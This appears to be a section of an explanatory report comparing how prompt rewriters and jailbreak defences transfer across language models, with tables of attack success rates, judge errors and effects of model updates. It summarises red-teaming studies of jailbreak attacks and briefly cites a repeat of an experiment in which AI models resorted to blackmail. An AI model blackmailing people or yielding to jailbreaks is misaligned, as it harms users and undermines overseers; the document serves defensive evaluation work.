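P-Aligner learned from Llama-3.1-8B's answers, but it improved GPT-4-turbo by 50 points and Llama by 22, so it clearly learned something useful beyond one model. The results also support BPO, a rival method. When P-Aligner's developers tested BPO, it improved three models that Cheng and colleagues had not tested.

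The paper reports smaller headline gains, 28.35 points for GPT-4-turbo and 8.69 for Gemma-2-SimPO, partly because it measures them against BPO instead of the original request. They are also below the table's gains over BPO (35.1 and 10.0), probably because the paper's average includes a fifth test, ArenaHard. Both rewriters helped less on ArenaHard, whose prompts Song and colleagues suggest are already specific and clear.

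The gain also depends on what else is in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, P-Aligner with URIAL scored only slightly better than P-Aligner alone, so the two methods seem to provide much of the same benefit. Song and colleagues left out system prompts, apart from URIAL's own context, to isolate the rewriter's effect. A product with a carefully written system prompt may gain less from P-Aligner.

Some of a prompt rewriter's faults will also persist whichever model it is used with. Cheng and colleagues found that BPO sometimes narrowed a general request too much, and that when a user asked for a summary, it tended to alter the passage as well as the instruction. Any model given the rewritten prompt would then summarise the wrong text.

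### More helpful answers, but not necessarily safer ones

All these gains are based on which answer a judge prefers. Neither team ran a separate safety test, so these results don't show whether the rewriters reduce attack success or cause false refusals.

Both teams intended their rewriters to improve safety. Cheng and colleagues told ChatGPT to make unsafe prompts harmless while keeping the topic, and they found examples of this when they read 500 of BPO's rewrites. P-Aligner's principles include telling the model to refuse content that violates privacy or ethics, and 1,500 of its 10,000 starting instructions came from a collection about harmlessness. But Cheng and colleagues' instructions to the GPT-4 judge listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and did not mention safety. A rewriter could score well on those criteria just by getting models to write fuller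 answers.

A safety rewriter might plausibly work on many models. If it turned a request for a poison into a question about avoiding poisoning, the main model would never see the dangerous version, and its own safety training would matter less. To test this, researchers would have to measure attack success and false refusals on several models, each using the same rewriter.

### A small test of safety defences on two models

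Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, did measure attack success. They tried four defences on two small open models, using 20 jailbreak prompts on each:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword blacklist | 35% | 25% |
| Self-reminder in the system prompt | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the request | 60% | 5% |
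| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

Paraphrasing nearly eliminated successful attacks on one model but seemed to make the other slightly less safe. Self-reminders cut the attack success rate by 40 percentage points on both. If these results held up, they would show that self-reminders transfer between the two models and paraphrasing doesn't.

The apparent harm to Mistral is the weakest finding. Successful attacks rose from 10 to 12 out of 20, or from 50% to 60%. Each model answered each prompt only once, with some randomness in its choice of words. If attacks on Mistral succeed half the time, the number of successes in 20 attempts will typically vary by about two from one run to the next. Niloy and Rahaman call the result a "directional signal" and do not claim to have found a mechanism. After paraphrasing, attacks succeeded 12 times on Mistral and once on the other model, a difference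 too large to be explained by this kind of chance.

Part of this result could still come from the judge, which was a simple set of rules, not a language model. It counted an answer as a refusal if it was very short or contained one of a fixed list of phrases, and as a successful attack otherwise. The listed phrases used only straight apostrophes, so a refusal containing "I can’t" with a curly apostrophe could be recorded as a successful attack. In the larger part of the study, which tested seven models without defences, the rules misjudged at least 80 refusals in this way. Forty-nine came from Llama-3.1-8B, nearly half of its 102 recorded successes, and none came from Mistral. The judge also counted many confused replies as successes. Some of Llama's improvement after paraphrasing may therefore be a change in how it worded its refusals, or a change from confused replies to plain refusals.

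When a language-model judge scored the undefended models, it rated 62.0% of Mistral's answers at least partly harmful but only 18.4% of Llama's, although the rules had put both at around 40%. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated this second judge either, and in a preliminary check a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm. They did not use the judge to score the defences.

Another problem is that each model paraphrased requests for itself. When the target changed from Llama to Mistral, the rewriter changed too, so Mistral may have been a poor paraphraser. Separating the rewriter's effect from the target's would require testing all four pairings of rewriter and target. BPO and P-Aligner avoid this problem because they use the same rewriter for every target.

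The self-reminder result looks more consistent, but Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often the reminder made either model refuse harmless requests. They tested the other three defences on ten harmless requests, and none were wrongly blocked. That is only weak reassurance, because a filter that blocks one harmless request in ten would still pass such a test about 35% of the time. Xie and colleagues' reminder did little for Vicuna in an earlier test, so the same effect may not appear in every model.

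### A larger comparison

Hong and colleagues tested nine defences with 100 harmful requests on 11 models. They used six of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, through the providers' online services and ran five smaller ones themselves. The table shows the attack success rate before and after applying four of the defences that act mainly on the input. "Helped" is the share of model-and-attack combinations in which the defence lowered that rate by more than one percentage point.

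| Defence | Hosted models | Helped | Local models | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the request from the model's first answer | 26.5% → 4.6% | 78.1% | 37.9% → 10.3% | 87.0% |
| Word-based input filter | 26.6% → 9.9% | 70.5% | 37.9% → 7.4% | 86.0% |
| Randomly altered requests | 26.5% → 22.8% | 49.0% | 37.9% → 30.5% | 65.0% |
| Tuned safety prompt | not tested | – | 37.9% → 41.2% | 39.0% |

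The first three defences lowered the average in both groups but did little in many individual combinations. Altering requests at random helped in only about half of the hosted cases. The local models also faced four extra attacks, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable.

Whether a defence seems to work better on one group of models can depend on whether its effect is measured in percentage points or as the share of successful attacks it removes. Reconstructing the request gained more percentage points on the local models (27.7 against 22.0), but it removed a larger share of the successful attacks on the hosted ones (83% against 73%). A developer who reads only one of these figures could misjudge where the defence works best.

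The two strongest defences in the table also severely harmed performance in both groups of models. Reconstructing requests cut accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions from 89.2% to 10.7% in the hosted models and from 73.8% to 15.1% in the local models. The input filter did nearly as much harm. Random alteration left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged, but it protected the models much less. A defence can therefore keep both its protection and its faults on a new model.

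According to the main judge, the tuned safety prompt raised the local models' overall rate of harmful answers by 3.2 points. It turned a safe answer into a harmful one for 17.7% of the attacks, though it prevented harmful answers for others. Depending on the attack, its effect ranged from a reduction of 36.2 points to an increase of 25.5. A second judge found no clear overall effect, so it isn't certain that the prompt was harmful, but there is little sign that it was reliably useful.

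### Why the same prompt has different effects

A prompt can add less protection to a model that safety training has already made resistant to attack. Without any defence, the attacks that Hong and colleagues tried on every model succeeded on average 4.7% of the time against GPT-5.2, 11.0% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 49.2% against DeepSeek-V3. A perfect defence could therefore lower the success rate by only 4.7 percentage points on GPT-5.2, while one that stopped half of the successful attacks on DeepSeek-V3 would lower it by almost 25. GPT-5.2's low starting rate probably explains many of the combinations in which defences didn't help. However, one attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of attempts, so a prompt that stopped it would still be valuable.

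Too little safety training can also make a safety prompt less effective, as Xie and colleagues concluded from their results with Vicuna. A reminder probably helps most when a model has learned to refuse harmful requests but doesn't do so consistently.

A low attack success rate doesn't always come from safety training. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests but only 24.8% of disguised ones, because it often failed to understand the disguised versions. An input method that makes requests clearer could remove this accidental protection. That might explain why paraphrasing failed on Mistral-7B. Niloy and Rahaman instead suggest that paraphrasing removed wording the model relied on to recognise danger, but neither explanation has been tested.

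Models also differ in how they respond to text from the operator. GPT-4o-mini followed CoSA's safety configs less well when researchers added examples to its prompt, while Llama-3.1-8B followed them better. Cultural prompting moved most models closer to the named country but moved Llama 3.1 further away. Rewriters may transfer more consistently partly because they depend less on how a model responds to operator text. BPO mostly makes the user's request clearer, which can help any model. A system prompt that restricts what users can get requires the model to put the operator ahead of the user, and models have had different amounts of training to do that.

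A third difference is sensitivity to format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between parts of a prompt. On some tasks, these changes moved Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The best format for one model was a poor guide to the best format for another. These tests measured accuracy, not safety, and used models from 2023, but newer guard models also differ in how much format affects them. In Young's test, the template had a large effect on ShieldGemma-2B and almost none on Qwen3Guard-8B.

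A safety prompt that fails on a new model may have the right rules in a layout that suits the old model. Before rewriting the rules, the home-care service could test the same text in several layouts to see how much the results vary.

### When the model is updated

An update to a model can change a prompt's effect even if the developer changes nothing. BPO provides a fairly controlled example, because Cheng and colleagues tried it on versions of Vicuna before and after extra training on people's preferences. They used DPO and PPO, an older method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to prefer. With GPT-4 as judge, these were BPO's gains on each version:

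| Version | Vicuna-7b | Vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| After PPO | +14.8 | +12.3 |
| After DPO | +12.8 | +11.2 |

The rewriter still helped after every kind of training, but less. With Claude as judge, the gain also shrank in three of the four cases. Extra training and better prompts seem to fix some of the same weaknesses, so a method's benefit may fade as models improve. Similarly, URIAL matched tuned versions of two older models but fell well behind the tuned versions of newer ones.

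A prompt can be more useful in a newer model than in an older one. In the 2026 repeat of Anthropic's blackmail experiment, adding a single rule had a much larger effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash than on the earlier V3.2. The two models behaved almost identically without the rule, so a developer who tested them only without it would not have known that its effect differed.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, might gain less from a prompt rewriter because they may already do some of what it does, such as working out what a vague request means. This is only a guess, since the BPO and P-Aligner tests didn't include any reasoning models.

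Updates can also create false alarms. Under Niloy and Rahaman's rule-based judge, attack success appeared to rise from 16.8% on Llama-3-8B to 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. With the language-model judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The newer model was nearly as safe as the older one, but the rules counted many of its refusals as successful attacks. A company that monitors its assistant by searching for refusal phrases could make the same mistake after an update and add strict rules that the model doesn't need.

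Developers who rent a model have less control over when this happens. Hong and colleagues treat their results for hosted models as measurements from a particular date, because a provider can change the model behind a service. They recommend repeating the same tests over time. To do this, the home-care service would keep a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests and run it on each new version, with and without the safety prompt. If it tested only with the prompt, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the model itself or from how the model responds to the prompt.
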